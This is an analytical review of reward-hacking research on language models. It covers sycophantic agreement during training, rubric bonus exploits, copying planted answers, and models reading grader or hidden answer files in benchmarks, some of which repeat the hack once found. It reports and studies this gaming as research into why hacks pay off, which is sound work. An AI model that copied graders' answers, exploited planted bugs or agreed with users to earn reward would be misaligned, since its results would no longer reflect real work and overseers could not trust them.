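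The higher reward for a correct answer can matter only if the model can produce one. Before training, the model answered only about 25% of the questions correctly, so when a patient was wrong, trying to give the correct answer earned about 0.25 on average, while agreeing earned 0.5. The model's agreement with wrong patients, which the researchers call a suboptimal strategy, is therefore weaker evidence against the payoff account than it appears.

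Agreeing has an even greater advantage if the model can't distinguish the patients who are wrong from those who are right. By always agreeing, it earns a reward of 1 from the half who are right and 0.5 from the half who are wrong, for an average of 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestions would have to answer 75% of questions correctly to do as well. Even on the easiest questions the researchers used, the model started at 56% accuracy.

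The best strategy would be to give the correct answer when the model can find it and agree with the patient otherwise. At a 25% solve rate, this would earn about 0.81, only slightly more than agreeing every time, and the model would also have to detect when its own answer is reliable. A child faces a similar choice if a request earns a break twice as long as hitting does, but adults understand the request only one time in four.

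These figures are based on the assumptions that agreement always earns its credit and that the patient's suggestion doesn't help the model find the right answer. They also don't prove that payoff caused the result, because the model already agreed with some wrong patients before training, so the hack started with an advantage. A better test would be to raise the solve rate well above the threshold and see whether the model stops agreeing.

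### Larger bonuses and longer shortcuts

A hack that earns more reward should take over sooner. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this by adding a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1 to a model's score whenever its answer has an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular format. A larger bonus generally made hacking start sooner, but once it had started, the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast it spread. For the format bonus, the hack's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size.

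The researchers think that the model's ability to produce the feature determines this pace. When they simply asked the model for the required format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores could also contribute. If the bonus causes most of the variation in those scores, tripling it roughly triples the standard deviation too, so the update hardly changes.

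How soon hacking began also depended on whether good answers already tended to have the feature. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, and hacking with it took about 460 steps or more to begin. Some of the other features were about equally common in both, and hacking with those began between steps 68 and 116. Training for good answers may also make such a feature more common, much like the correctness-to-hack leakage that Moya and colleagues describe. There were only six such runs, so the pattern is plausible but not firm. In two more, hacking never began, perhaps because the model hardly ever produced the feature.

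In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made a hack take more work. They trained a model on mathematics problems and put the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could copy it. In other versions, they replaced the answer with a calculation of one, two or three steps, such as 3×3+3 for 12.

With the plain answer, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation delayed this, but the model still ended up close to full reward in every version. Horner and Day's participants gave up on a request when it took more effort, whereas this model still learned the harder hack and just took longer.

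The difference makes sense if effort affects a model's behavior only by changing its chance of success, because a model rarely fails at a few steps of easy arithmetic but often fails at a hard mathematics problem. Making a hack more laborious can therefore delay its uptake during training, and honest work may improve in the meantime, but the extra labor alone probably won't make the hack a bad choice.

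### Harder work after training

Effort also affects models that have finished training and receive no reward. Current payoffs can't be strengthening any behavior in these experiments, so the results show the effects of earlier training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic computer tasks with shortcuts available. In one task, searching a large log file for certain records properly took about eight tool calls, meaning commands to other software. One model instead found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it, using two calls.

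Thaman then made the tasks harder without changing the shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and all 13 models hacked more often. The hacking rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Claude's could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models. The proportional increase was largest for models that had rarely hacked. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose more than sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.9%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which hacked the most, went from 13.9% to 22.3%.

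Extra work may not be the whole reason, because the harder tasks also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks, which would make honest attempts fail more often. Thaman's reverse test is similarly ambiguous. Restricting file access and checking answers more strictly cut the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before. These changes resemble the sleeves that made hand mouthing harder, but some of the changes removed a hack altogether, which is closer to extinction.

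*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that most models hacked more as puzzles got harder, and it helps to separate effort from the chance of success. In its Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Going from three disks to seven raises the minimum from 7 moves to 127. A planted bug let the models break the size rule, and without that rule seven disks can be moved in 13 moves, so the honest solution became far more laborious than the hack.

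The researchers made Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word, harder in a different way, by reducing the number of guesses from six to two. This leaves less honest work to do but makes that work much more likely to fail. If hacking rises here too, effort can't be the reason. A low chance of success appears to be enough to increase hacking, as we would expect from the payoff equations for training.

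Each model played each puzzle only ten times at each level of difficulty, so a jump from 20% to 40% could come from two games. The overall trend is based on 750 games across five models and three puzzles, so it is much more reliable than any single comparison.

### Finding the hack, and finding it again

The same researchers also varied how hard the hack was to reach. They hid the secret Wordle word in a file and ran each of the five models 30 times at each of six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt said where the file was. At the next, the file was in the model's own folder with other files. They then buried it deeper, and at the hardest level they encrypted it and put the key elsewhere. Hacking declined as the file became harder to reach.

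Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, but neither read it in any of its 150 runs at the other levels. At the second level, a single command to list the files would have revealed it. That is too little work to explain a drop from 100% to zero, so these models probably didn't look. They may also have taken the prompt's mention of the file as permission to use it, in which case reading it would hardly count as a hack.

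In another experiment, the researchers told the models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or replaced if they failed. These promises and threats barely changed hack rates, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked somewhat less. Forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them.

Models that found a hack usually kept using it, and the researchers call hacking "addictive". In this experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Three models hacked at least once in their 20 runs each, and after a first hack they almost always hacked again.

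Part of this pattern could appear even if the first hack had no effect. If a model hacked in every game of half its runs and in no game of the others, its overall hack rate would be 50%, but its rate after a first hack would be 100%. Differences between runs can't be the full explanation, because the first hack often came after several games without one, so something changed during the run.

One explanation, the simplest, is that the model now knew where the file was. It had to search for the hack only once, and repeating it took almost no effort. In one run, after decrypting the file in one game, Gemini began the next by checking whether the same approach would work. Winning may also have encouraged repetition, but this hack reliably helps a model win, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Some of the other hacks in the collection were easy to carry out but barely improved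 the models' results. If models repeated those just as consistently, knowing how to carry out a hack would matter more than its payoff.
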